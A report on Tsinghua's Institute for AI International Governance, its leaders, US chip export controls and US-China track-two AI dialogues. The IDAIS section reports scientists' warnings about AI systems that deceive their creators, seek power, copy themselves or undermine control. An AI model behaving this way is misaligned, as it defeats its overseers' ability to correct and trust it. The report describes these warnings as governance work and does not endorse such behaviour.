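# Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance in US-China AI relations

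## The institute, its people and its first Western contacts, 2020 to 2022

The Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) is a research institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its staff study how governments, companies and international bodies might govern artificial intelligence together, and it hosts a recurring international forum on the subject. Tsinghua approved the institute in April 2020, and the science policy scholar Xue Lan has been its dean from the start. Xue trained and taught in the United States and now holds several advisory posts under the Chinese state. The institute comes up in discussions of US-China relations because of his ties to both countries. Xue has commented on US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and he and his colleagues have joined talks with Western experts about the risks of AI.

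I-AIIG is a "university-level" institute, which at a Chinese university means that it sits alongside the schools and departments rather than inside one. It states two aims in its *Overview*, to raise Tsinghua's academic influence and policy leadership in the world and to provide "intellectual support for China's active engagement in this arena". So I-AIIG is a scholarly institute that also openly aims to help China in international negotiations over AI. Its website links to the foreign ministry and to the ministries for industry and for science.

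Two vice deans serve under Xue. Liang Zheng is a professor in Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management, and I-AIIG's *Professor Liang Zheng Delivers Keynote Speech at Online Conference* (2026) lists him as vice dean in April 2026. The other is Xiao Qian, a former diplomat whose second job, discussed below, causes much confusion. The computer scientist Andrew Yao chairs the academic committee. He won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, in 2000. According to I-AIIG's profile *Andrew Chi-Chih Yao*, he taught at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Princeton before he left Princeton for Tsinghua in 2004. I-AIIG's *Academic Committee* also lists Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, and senior Chinese scientists such as Zhang Bo and Gao Wen.

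In December 2020, Tsinghua introduced Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, as the institute's honorary dean. Fu had joined the foreign service in 1978 and served as ambassador to the Philippines, Australia and the United Kingdom. According to Tsinghua, she was also vice-chairperson of the Foreign Affairs Committee of the 13th National People's Congress, China's national legislature from 2018 to 2023. I-AIIG's current leadership list has a dean and two vice deans but no honorary dean, so it is unclear whether she held the title after 2020.

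### Xue Lan's American and Chinese ties

Xue took a first degree in Changchun, in north-eastern China, then two master's degrees at the State University of New York at Stony Brook. Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh gave him a doctorate in engineering and public policy in 1991. He taught at George Washington University, in the US capital, as an assistant professor and went home in 1996 to a post at Tsinghua. From 2000 to 2018, as Schwarzman College's *LAN XUE* sets out, he rose from associate dean to dean of the School of Public Policy and Management. He is now dean of Schwarzman College, a Tsinghua master's programme for students from around the world that bears the name of the American financier Stephen Schwarzman. (English biographies variously call him "dean" and "director" of I-AIIG. The Chinese title, *yuanzhang*, is the same one he holds at Schwarzman College.)

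Xue Lan has kept up his American connections. He is an adjunct professor in Carnegie Mellon's Department of Engineering and Public Policy, the field of his doctorate, and the university is also listed among I-AIIG's partners. Georgetown University's biography, *Xue Lan*, lists him as co-convener of the faculty group on business and trade in its initiative for dialogue between American and Chinese scholars, and as a member of the group on managing strategic competition. The biography still lists him as dean of the public policy school, a post he left in 2018, so it is poor evidence that he belongs to either group today.

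The Brookings Institution's profile of Xue lists him as a nonresident senior fellow, meaning an outside scholar, in its John L. Thornton China Center in Washington. But his name was missing from the centre's list of people in Brookings's *Experts* in January 2026. The fellowship may have lapsed and left the profile out of date, or the list may be incomplete. Several other biographies repeat the affiliation, including SCAI's *Lan XUE* (2025), from a Singapore government site, but such notes tend to copy earlier ones, so they don't settle the matter. It seems safest to treat him as a long-standing Brookings fellow whose current status is unclear.

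In China, Xue's post most directly related to AI is chair of the National Expert Committee on Next Generation AI Governance, a state advisory body. Fudan University's *Xue Lan* (2026) still listed him as chair in July 2026. Schwarzman College also lists him as a counsellor of the State Council, China's cabinet, and as co-convener of the group that evaluates public administration as a discipline for the council's Academic Degrees Committee. He sits on the standing committee of the national association for science and technology. At the United Nations, he belongs to a committee of experts on public administration and to the first leadership panel of the Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting on how to run the internet.

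Xue's advisory posts give him access to officials but no authority to speak for them, so his articles and interviews are not statements of Chinese policy, however closely they match it. Still, it would be surprising if a man with these posts publicly attacked a central position of his government. Criticising Washington is safe for him at home, so it reveals less about his private judgement than disagreeing with Beijing would.

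### Two Tsinghua bodies with some of the same people

A good part of Tsinghua's contact with Americans over AI goes through a different body, the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). CISS's *External Security Risks for China 2026* (2026) dates the center's founding to 7 November 2018, about a year and a half before Tsinghua approved I-AIIG. CISS is a foreign policy think tank that says it serves "China's foreign policy and national security endeavors". AI is one of many parts of its work, which also includes annual forecasts of security risks and surveys of Chinese opinion. Its director, Da Wei, is a professor of international relations. For advice, I-AIIG has an academic committee that includes computer scientists, while CISS has outside scholars who include the international relations specialists Wang Jisi and Yan Xuetong and a senior adviser to the China Association of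 Military Science.

I-AIIG treats CISS as a separate organisation and lists it on its website under links to other bodies. People confuse the two because Xiao Qian is both vice dean of I-AIIG and deputy director of CISS. She worked for the foreign ministry from 2003 to 2014, including at the embassies in Russia and Britain, and then for the legislature's Foreign Affairs Committee. From 2015 she also helped set up a strategy institute at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, where she organised several US-China expert meetings. She joined Tsinghua in January 2019 to work on establishing and developing both bodies, according to I-AIIG's profile *XIAO Qian*. She is now also the university's dean of international affairs. According to CISS's profile *XIAO Qian*, she has attended unofficial China-US talks on security and on AI and was a key organiser of the AI forum that I-AIIG hosts.

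Xue Lan also links I-AIIG to CISS. CISS's *XUE Lan* (2020) lists him as a member of the CISS academic committee in April 2020, the month I-AIIG was approved, and his name is still on the CISS roster. Fu Ying, the founding chair of CISS, was still its chair in July 2021, when she led a research trip to Inner Mongolia, according to CISS. She and Xiao both worked at the foreign ministry, the legislature's foreign affairs committee and the academy's strategy institute before moving to Tsinghua. The American partner in the best-known CISS dialogue on AI is Brookings, a think tank that lists Xue as a fellow. I-AIIG could not have set up that dialogue, which began in October 2019, six months before the institute existed, but the dates do not rule out a role for Xue himself.

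Xiao signed *China's vision for global AI governance* (July 2026), an article for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, as vice dean of I-AIIG, but CISS posted it on its own website. The editor's note describes the contents as the author's opinions.

I-AIIG's work can be distinguished from CISS's by who convened a meeting or signed a text. A meeting counts as I-AIIG's if the institute hosted or co-hosted it, and a report does if the institute published it in its own name. A meeting convened by CISS counts as CISS's, even if people from I-AIIG attended. What Xue or Xiao writes, signs or tells an interviewer is personal, even under an I-AIIG job title, unless the institute issued it as its own position. So the CGTN article is Xiao's, and the Brookings dialogue is a CISS dialogue in which an I-AIIG vice dean has taken part. Wider networks also count separately, such as the China AI Safety and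 Development Association (CnAISDA), a group of Chinese institutions that presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes.

Crediting I-AIIG with every meeting that had a Tsinghua participant makes it look like a busy back channel to Washington. By the stricter count, the institute's own activity in its first years consisted mostly of conferences and academic partnerships.

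### What official and unofficial talks can do

Diplomats sort talks between countries by who takes part. In track one talks, serving officials represent their governments and can commit their states as far as their instructions allow. In track two talks, scholars, company staff and former officials speak for themselves. They can try out ideas and take them back to their own countries, but they cannot commit any government to anything.

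China and the United States have used both track one and track two dialogues for AI. The Brookings dialogue is track two. In May 2026 the two countries' leaders met in Beijing and, according to CISS's *Research*, agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, which is track one.

The people at Tsinghua don't fit neatly into the definitions of official and unofficial. Fu Ying was a former diplomat who also held a post in the sitting legislature, and Xue is a professor and a counsellor of the State Council. Although neither could sign anything on China's behalf in an unofficial meeting, both were well placed to tell officials afterwards what the Americans had said, which is a large part of what makes such meetings useful to Americans. Their job titles don't show how much they passed on or whether anyone in government acted on it.

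### The forum of December 2020 and the contacts that followed

I-AIIG hosted its first large international event, the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum, on 18 and 19 December 2020, with the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) as international supporting partner. The theme was AI governance in "the Post-COVID World". I-AIIG counted 70 guests from governments, international organisations, universities and companies, and more than 200 people who joined online. It turned the proceedings into a white paper in Chinese and English, which it released during the G20 summit in 2021.

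Four of the speakers whom Tsinghua University (2020) named came from Western universities and organisations:

- Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from AI
- Yolanda Gil, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society
- Adrian Weller, programme director for AI at the Alan Turing Institute in London
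- Kay Firth-Butterfield, then head of AI and machine learning at the World Economic Forum

Officials from China's ministries of science and technology, foreign affairs, and industry and information technology gave keynotes. The United Nations speakers were Fabrizio Hochschild, the secretary-general's adviser on digital cooperation, and Zhao Houlin, head of the International Telecommunication Union. Tsinghua named no American official. Chinese officials were therefore speaking to UN officials and foreign academics, an arrangement that could not have produced an understanding between the Chinese and US governments.

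The university's summary of the forum's purpose is also mild. It mentions the use of AI in the pandemic for contact tracing and facial recognition, public worry about such uses, and the danger of new divides between those who benefit and those who don't. It does not mention rivalry with the United States, and the American chip controls of 2022 were still almost two years away. Both accounts come from the hosts, who would probably not dwell on any quarrel between speakers. Still, the forum put Tegmark, whose institute was already concerned with extreme risks from AI, on the same programme as Xue, Yao and Fu within nine months of I-AIIG's approval.

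The second forum, on 4 and 5 December 2021, was larger. I-AIIG gives more than 70 experts from 20 countries, the United States and Britain among them, and over 500 participants in the hall and online. It also claims three million views for the livestreams, a figure that probably says more about Chinese video platforms than about foreign interest. UNDP was again the partner. Song and Luan (2021), in *Experts advocate international AI cooperation, governance*, reported for the state-owned China Daily that Yao called for research into algorithms, computing power and privacy protection, and for a "balanced and inclusive" system of governance. (They call him chair of the institute, where he in fact chairs its academic committee.)

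Alongside the forums, I-AIIG recruited foreign scholars as advisers. Christoph Lütge, who directs the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI) at the Technical University of Munich, joined the academic committee in 2021. The tie was light. IEAI's notice also announces a similar seat for Lütge at an Indian university, and in it he says he is honoured to "lend my name and support". Liang Zheng visited Lütge and his colleagues in Munich in the summer of 2023, a trip that I-AIIG's *Liang Zheng Visits TUM's Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes as the first visit to an international partner since COVID.

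## Xue Lan on US chip controls and technology competition, 2022 to 2026

While I-AIIG was building these contacts, the US government began to cut China off from the best AI chips. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control office, released a rule that stopped Nvidia from selling Chinese customers its leading data-centre chip, the A100, or its successor, the H100. BIS has revised the controls several times since, mostly to tighten them. Xue Lan told a Chinese audience in 2024 that the controls were hurting China's AI companies, and less than a year later a state broadcaster reported his view that they had backfired. Whether these views are compatible depends partly on what the controls covered at the time.

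### What the rules restrict

BIS rates a chip by its "total processing performance" (TPP), roughly the amount of arithmetic it can do per second. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, give the formula:

TPP = 2 × MAC_TOPS × *b*

Running an AI model mostly means multiplying pairs of numbers and adding up the results. MAC_TOPS is the peak number of these multiply-and-add steps the chip can do per second, in trillions. It is multiplied by 2 because each step counts as two operations. *b* is the length of the numbers in bits. Chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, so multiplying by the length stops a chip from scoring better just by rounding more. If a chip has different scores at different lengths, the highest one counts.

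The 2022 rule covered chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The full-size H100 does about 495 trillion multiply-and-add steps per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832, more than three times the threshold. (It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but the score is the same.) The A100 scored 4,992, just over the threshold.

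A chip had to reach both limits, which left Nvidia an easy way out. It slowed down the connections and sold the results to China as the A800 and the H800, with their processing power for AI almost intact. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), Nvidia made the A800 simply by blowing fuses on A100s. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, and has nothing to do with Tsinghua's CISS.)

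The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). From 16 November 2023, the speed of a chip's connections no longer mattered (National Law Review, 2023). A chip fell under the controls if it exceeded either the old processing threshold or a new one for "performance density", the TPP score divided by the chip's area. In 2024 BIS added limits on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration declined to enforce.

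The US loosened its controls in December 2025, when it approved sales to China of the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. The bureau had previously presumed that it would refuse licences for such sales, but it now considers them case by case if the chip scores under 21,000 and has a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter must certify, among other things, that the sales won't delay any American order and that China will get no more than half as many of the chips as US customers do. The H100 is under both limits, so Nvidia could now apply to sell the chip that the 2022 rule had kept out of China. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the best chip available in the US had scored 23.6 times as high as the best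 one exportable to China. Approval of the H200 cut that to 3.54 times, the same gap as under the original rule.

In November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the controls again. Chinese companies had been renting restricted chips in data centres abroad, and BIS wanted to stop them from getting round the limits on shipments this way (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the rule. Since 19 November, a supplier has needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows that the centre will provide companies based in China with more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) in total. That is equivalent to about 758 H100s, a small cluster by current standards. Data centres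 already providing this much have 90 days to get a licence. BIS also began to require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, on the grounds that buyers there might pass them on.

| Rule | Limit | The H100 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | TPP of 4,800 or more, and connections of 600 GB/s or more | 15,832 and 900 GB/s | Restricted |
| October 2023 | TPP of 4,800 or more, or high performance density | 15,832 | Restricted |
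| January 2026 | TPP under 21,000, and memory bandwidth under 6,500 GB/s | 15,832 and 3,350 GB/s | BIS may license sales to China |
| November 2026 | 12,000,000 TPP in total for remote use by companies based in China | About 758 chips | Suppliers need a licence above this number |

US policy therefore loosened and tightened within the same year. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), from 2 December, describes a choice between making deals with China and enforcing the controls strictly, and treats something in between as more likely than either. (One such deal would be "chips for safety", in which China cooperates on AI safety in return for looser controls.)

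### "Choked" computing power and the "small yard"

Xue spoke most frankly about chips on 1 April 2024, in a keynote at a Chinese academic conference on the digital economy. The stricter thresholds had taken effect less than five months earlier. He said that China had more than 130 large language models by then, but that many companies had built theirs by putting a "shell" on a foreign open-source model or by combining several of these into a bigger one. In the translation by Geopolitechs (2024), he described the country's computing power as "choked" and said the American ban on the A100 and H100 was affecting many companies. He also thought the gap between Chinese and American language models had widened.

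Most of his complaints were about China, though. He said Chinese data was poor because companies couldn't make money by cleaning it, and investors were short-sighted, partly because they worried that capital-market policy would change. He thought Chinese innovation still moved in sequence from academic research to engineering to products, and he wanted researchers, engineers and the market to work as one ecosystem. He called for fair competition among private, state-owned and foreign firms, and for more openness to foreign talent, with OpenAI's international staff as the example to follow.

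This speech is probably the best guide to Xue's own views, since it must have been uncomfortable to tell a Chinese audience that the country's AI models lacked originality and were falling behind. The speech is also an admission by a critic of the controls that they were working, at least in the narrow sense that Chinese companies had less computing power than they wanted.

In a seminar at the China Development Forum 2024, Xue discussed the American description of the policy as "small yard, high fence", meaning that the US strictly guards a few technologies and leaves the rest open. He attributed the phrase to Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, and asked what really counts as a small yard. He argued that solving humanity's problems would take more cooperation on AI between China and the United States.

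It was a fair question, and the later rules gave more reason to ask it. BIS began with two numerical limits for one kind of chip, then added controls on memory, a worldwide licensing system and controls on renting chips in third countries. A defender of the controls could reply that most of these additions protect the same technology against new workarounds, such as the A800 or a rented cluster in Malaysia. That argument fits the 2023 and November 2026 rules, but it fits the AI Diffusion Rule less well, because that rule also covered the weights of some AI models (the numbers a model learns in training) and applied to friendly countries as well as hostile ones.

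### From DeepSeek to the "second half" of AI

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which CSIS judged broadly comparable to the best American models of mid-2024. DeepSeek had reported a very low computing cost for R1's predecessor, V3, and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in one day. The state broadcaster CGTN interviewed Xue the next month. According to CGTN's *DeepSeek shows how innovation can outpace raw computing power, says expert*, he said that the US restrictions had driven Chinese companies to innovate and that this showed such embargoes were counterproductive.

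CGTN published this as a one-paragraph summary, with no direct quotation, beside a two-and-a-half-minute video. "Counterproductive" may therefore be the broadcaster's word, and CGTN had a strong incentive to pick the most quotable version of what he said. The milder point, that Chinese firms innovated under pressure, is more likely to be his own.

Xue (2026), in *Xue Lan on AI Governance*, argues that better models and more computing power will not change society by themselves. He was speaking at a Tsinghua conference on the digital economy in 2026, and a Tsinghua institute posted the speech on 30 July. The speech does not mention export controls. His main example is the car. Early cars were amusements for the rich. They spread after Ford cut the price of the Model T from $850 to $300 and governments built proper roads, and then came petrol stations, car loans, insurance, driving licences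 and traffic lights. He suggests that today's language models are like the engines of those early cars.

Xue says AI has entered its "second half", in which the main task is to put it to use. Californian officials once told him that self-driving lorries were technically ready for long motorway journeys but would arrive slowly because the drivers' unions opposed them. He expects an advantage for countries that combine computing infrastructure, institutions to govern data, organisations that can change how they work, and public trust. He thinks China starts well on trust because its people are relatively positive about AI in surveys.

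This argument is convenient for someone in a country short of chips, since American export controls can directly affect only one of the four, but Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) also treats the spread of AI through society as increasingly important in the competition. Putting AI to use also takes chips, however. When millions of people tried DeepSeek's app in early 2025, the company had outages and stopped accepting new users. DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks, while CSIS thought it far more likely that the company had run out of computing capacity.

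Xue's three statements, which are his own rather than I-AIIG positions, are compatible. A chip shortage can hold companies back this year and also give them a reason to develop substitutes that help later, and organisation and trust can matter even when a country is short of chips. His emphasis did change, from a handicap in 2024 to an incentive in 2025 to one condition among four in 2026. The audience may explain part of the change, since the remark most flattering to Chinese industry appeared on an international state channel. Calling the controls "counterproductive" is a stronger claim than the others, because it means they left the United States worse off than it would have been without them.

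### Whether the controls backfired

Other scholars support the first half of Xue's claim, that the restrictions pushed Chinese firms to innovate. Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT write that controls create "powerful incentives" to develop alternatives. They cite DeepSeek, whose engineers reworked their training methods to cope with the H800's slow connections, and Britain's old ban on exporting textile machinery, which failed to keep the technology from rivals in Europe and America. Liu and Lee (2026), in *Strategic Stalemates*, argue from a legal standpoint that the controls often unintentionally boost China's self-reliance and research.

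CSIS accepts that the H800's limits steered DeepSeek towards some kinds of efficiency, but rejects the conclusion. AI companies everywhere were already trying to get more out of each chip, and DeepSeek's parent company, a hedge fund, was doing so before the controls existed. Nvidia also couldn't make enough chips to meet demand, so any chip China didn't get went to another buyer, usually an American one. DeepSeek's success with few chips doesn't show that it would have done worse with many. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, seems to agree. "Money has never been the problem for us", he said in July 2024, naming the bans on advanced chips as the problem instead.

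DeepSeek is also weak evidence about the controls in force when Xue spoke. The company reported training V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until late 2023 and which performed AI arithmetic about as fast as the banned H100. Its success therefore mostly shows what a good team could do under the weaker first version of the rule.

By late 2026 there was better evidence on whether Chinese substitutes could fill the gap. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the country's largest AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts its capacity at the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, rising to 141,000 in early 2028. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that this is about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They attribute Huawei's lag behind Nvidia in performance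 and efficiency to the export controls. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's total computing power. Huawei is improving, and Chinese factories are making more of the memory it lacks, but Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from almost threefold in 2026 to ninefold in 2028.

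Chinese AI companies also kept using American chips where they could. The Russian site ServerNews, in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), relayed a South China Morning Post estimate that China would have remote use of foreign computing power worth about a million H100s in 2026, roughly twelve times the computing power at Horinger. The consultancy SemiAnalysis, as reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), found that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had reached China itself. Both numbers are rough, but if they are close to right, the strength of Chinese models in 2025 and 2026 owes a good deal to Nvidia and does not prove that innovation had freed Chinese firms from needing American chips.

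When the H200 became available, Chinese companies reportedly ordered about two million of them. McGuire, who opposes the sales, calculates in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* that even one million would have raised the computing power China installed in 2026 by 250 per cent over what its own chips could provide. The Chinese government was less keen. Roy (2026) notes in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said China was "rejecting" the H200. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) reports that Chinese regulators had already banned imports of two weaker Nvidia chips, and argues that Beijing will pursue self-sufficiency whatever Washington sells. If so, the controls have done less to build China's chip industry than Xue's argument implies.

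The substitutes show signs of becoming usable. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examined that claim in August 2026, after the leak of a transcript in which Liang discussed Huawei's AI systems in detail. Training one large model on domestic chips is an achievement, but it doesn't make up for the shortage of such chips.

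On this evidence, the controls have so far slowed China more than they have helped it, so "counterproductive" is too strong. The long-term effect is harder to predict. The British textile ban failed, but only over decades, and an American official who thinks the next few years of AI will be decisive might accept delaying China by only five years. A harder test of Xue's claim will begin on 17 February 2027, the deadline for existing foreign data centres to get a licence or stop renting large numbers of restricted chips to Chinese companies. After that, Chinese developers will have to rely much more on Huawei.

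## Unofficial talks and academic exchanges with Western experts, 2019 to 2026

Chinese and American experts met to discuss AI throughout the years of chip controls. People from I-AIIG took part in several of these unofficial talks, mostly ones run by other organisations.

### The Brookings dialogue on AI and national security

The oldest channel is the dialogue between Brookings and CISS. It goes back to a July 2019 session on AI at Tsinghua's World Peace Forum, a security conference. In the 2025 Brookings webinar *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations*, Xiao Qian recalled that Brookings approached Fu Ying, the chair of CISS, after the session about a dialogue on AI and national security. The first round took place in October 2019. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) count 14 rounds by June 2026 in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China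 and the U.S*. The teams met in third countries, and online during the pandemic. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation funded the dialogue.

CISS runs the Chinese side of the talks, and Xiao is I-AIIG's link to them. Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) does not list Xue Lan as a member of the Chinese team. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, was leading the American side by the time of the webinar.

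Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, thought some of its most useful early work was an exchange of memos on how AI systems fail. If Americans believed that China didn't understand these failures, they would expect it to rush unsafe systems into service and have a reason to cut corners themselves. Chinese planners could reason the same way about the United States. The memos gave each team evidence that the other knew the dangers.

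The teams also worked through imaginary crises written by Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution at Stanford. In her scenarios, an AI-enabled weapon caused an accident, and she deliberately did not say whose weapon it was. Chinese and American experts played on the same teams when they met in person.

The Chinese and American teams' best-known product is a glossary, which they published in August 2024. By April of that year, when CISS released an interim report, the Chinese team had proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42, and they had reached a joint interpretation of 25. The first six terms they discussed included "autonomous weapons systems", "lethality" and "human-machine interaction". Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains that the teams compared the definitions their governments had already published for these terms, rather than looking for compromise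 definitions.

China and the United States can define the same term very differently. In a 2018 paper for the United Nations, China wrote that one characteristic of a lethal autonomous weapon is that nobody can stop it once it has started. The Pentagon's definition covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. A ban on "autonomous weapons" could therefore cover far more weapons under the Pentagon's definition than under China's, which might cover almost none.

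The experts agreed that AI-enabled weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight and follow the laws of war, including the rules that attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians and must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. They also agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

The two sides agreed less about the future of AI. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings's China centre, had the impression that the Chinese experts were more sceptical about when, or whether, AI would match human thinking in general. Xiao believed the dialogue had met its original aim of building understanding among the experts, but she admitted that political tension had limited progress and new sanctions had sometimes made the talks harder.

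### The scientists' channel

Xue has been more prominent among scientists who warn of extreme risks. In May 2024 he, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and 21 others published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in the journal *Science*. They warned of large-scale misuse and of an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems.

The paper recommends that governments set up fast-acting expert bodies and require developers of the most advanced AI to show that their plans keep the risks acceptable. It calls for rules with automatic triggers, so that strict requirements take effect if AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. For exceptionally capable systems, it recommends that governments be ready to license development, halt it, and require security that can keep out another state's hackers. It also calls for companies and public funders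 to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

These rules would bind Chinese companies as much as American ones, so Xue's signature is better evidence of real concern about AI than his criticism of Washington is, although signing a paper with 24 other people required little of him.

Several of the same scientists meet in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Bengio, Yao, Stuart Russell and Tsinghua's Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first meeting near Oxford in October 2023, and an organisation called the Safe AI Forum supports the series. According to the organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, Xue signed the next two statements:

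- Beijing, March 2024. The signatories called for a ban on developing AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks.
- Venice, September 2024. They called AI safety a "global public good" and asked for international agreements on emergencies, stronger safety guarantees from developers, and research into ways to verify what developers and states claim.

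The Venice statement addressed a weakness in the Beijing statement, since a ban is of little use between rivals who can't check each other's compliance.

Xue also attended the Shanghai meeting of July 2025, though it is unclear whether he signed its statement. The scientists there cited growing evidence that AI systems already deceive people and undermine attempts to control them. They called for mandatory safety tests, limits on AI behaviour that an international body could help verify, and systems that are safe by design.

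The fifth meeting, in London in 2026, focused on AI misuse. Its statement warns that people with minimal technical skill will be able to carry out some state-level cyberattacks within a year, and calls for states to work together to prevent this and the biological misuse that may follow. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists Yao and Russell, who both sit on I-AIIG's academic committee, among the signatories, but does not mention Xue.

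### The Mundie-Summers dialogue

The China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue has better-connected members but is less publicly documented. The Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs (CPIFA), which specialises in unofficial diplomacy, convenes it. Craig Mundie, once Microsoft's chief research and strategy officer, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, lead the American side.

Xue attended the third meeting, a video call on 28 February 2025, along with a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, a former deputy secretary-general of the State Council and a senior vice president of Baidu. The topic was "Current Risks in AI Governance and Proposed Recommendations". CPIFA's *The Third Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully* (2025) gives none of the recommendations and reports only that both sides thought the subject important and wanted to keep talking.

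Xue's only confirmed part in this dialogue is one video call, and it is uncertain whether he attended any other meetings. CPIFA's *The Second Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully* (2024), about a call held the previous August, names only two members of the Chinese delegation, and he isn't one of them. There seems to be no public account of the first meeting or of any after the third.

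### A Chinese counterpart for foreign safety institutes

In February 2025, Xue introduced CnAISDA at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*.

CnAISDA was founded in February 2025. Concordia AI described the launch in its newsletter for January to March 2025, and I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) confirms the month. Some sources give a later date, including *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) from MIRI, a Californian institute that warns of human extinction from AI, which puts the founding in June 2025. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published a long study of CnAISDA that June, which may explain the mistake.

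*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes CnAISDA as a coalition whose main job is to represent China abroad. The British and American AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models. CnAISDA shows few signs of taking on such work, although some of its members do their own testing. As a network, it gives foreigners a Chinese counterpart without forcing Beijing to choose one institution over its rivals or to impose new rules on Chinese companies.

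Tsinghua is one of CnAISDA's eight founding members, along with Peking University, several research laboratories and two think tanks with government ties. I-AIIG is not a founding member in its own right, but CnAISDA's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua, and Singer and colleagues count Xue, Yao and Fu Ying among CnAISDA's key people. They find its claim of government support credible, though they cannot say exactly how it relates to the government.

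I-AIIG has since helped CnAISDA receive foreign visitors. In July 2026 it co-hosted a closed-door session in Shanghai with CISS and other organisations for more than 70 people. They included delegates from Britain, the United States, Singapore and India, as well as science officials from foreign embassies. Xue spoke about how to assess a country's AI capabilities, and the participants discussed whether countries could recognise each other's safety standards.

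Contact with the US government's own institute, which the Trump administration has renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is harder. Singer and colleagues expected the administration's preference for AI's opportunities over its risks to hinder it.

### The institute's own visits and meetings

Most of I-AIIG's own exchanges are short visits. When two researchers from the Safe AI Forum visited on 2 July 2025, they and their hosts discussed preparations for that year's IDAIS meeting and the possibility of hosting it together, according to I-AIIG (2025). The meeting opened in Shanghai less than three weeks later with two Shanghai institutes as the forum's partners, so I-AIIG did not co-host it.

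The forum's second visit, on 6 March 2026, was more substantive. Its visiting researchers presented designs for international agreements on extreme AI risks and ways to verify that countries comply. Liang Zheng and Xiao Qian attended, and I-AIIG (2026) also lists people from CnAISDA and from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry. Researchers who work for a Chinese ministry therefore heard the proposals directly, which is about as much as such a visit can achieve.

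Ten days later, Liang received a delegation from Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center to discuss academic exchange and trends in AI governance.

Three of the institute's research fellows visited Berlin from 30 June to 2 July that year. They discussed human oversight of AI at the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (I-AIIG, 2026) and safety tests for advanced models at BIFOLD, a university research centre (I-AIIG, 2026). Their last stop was the Global Public Policy Institute, a think tank.

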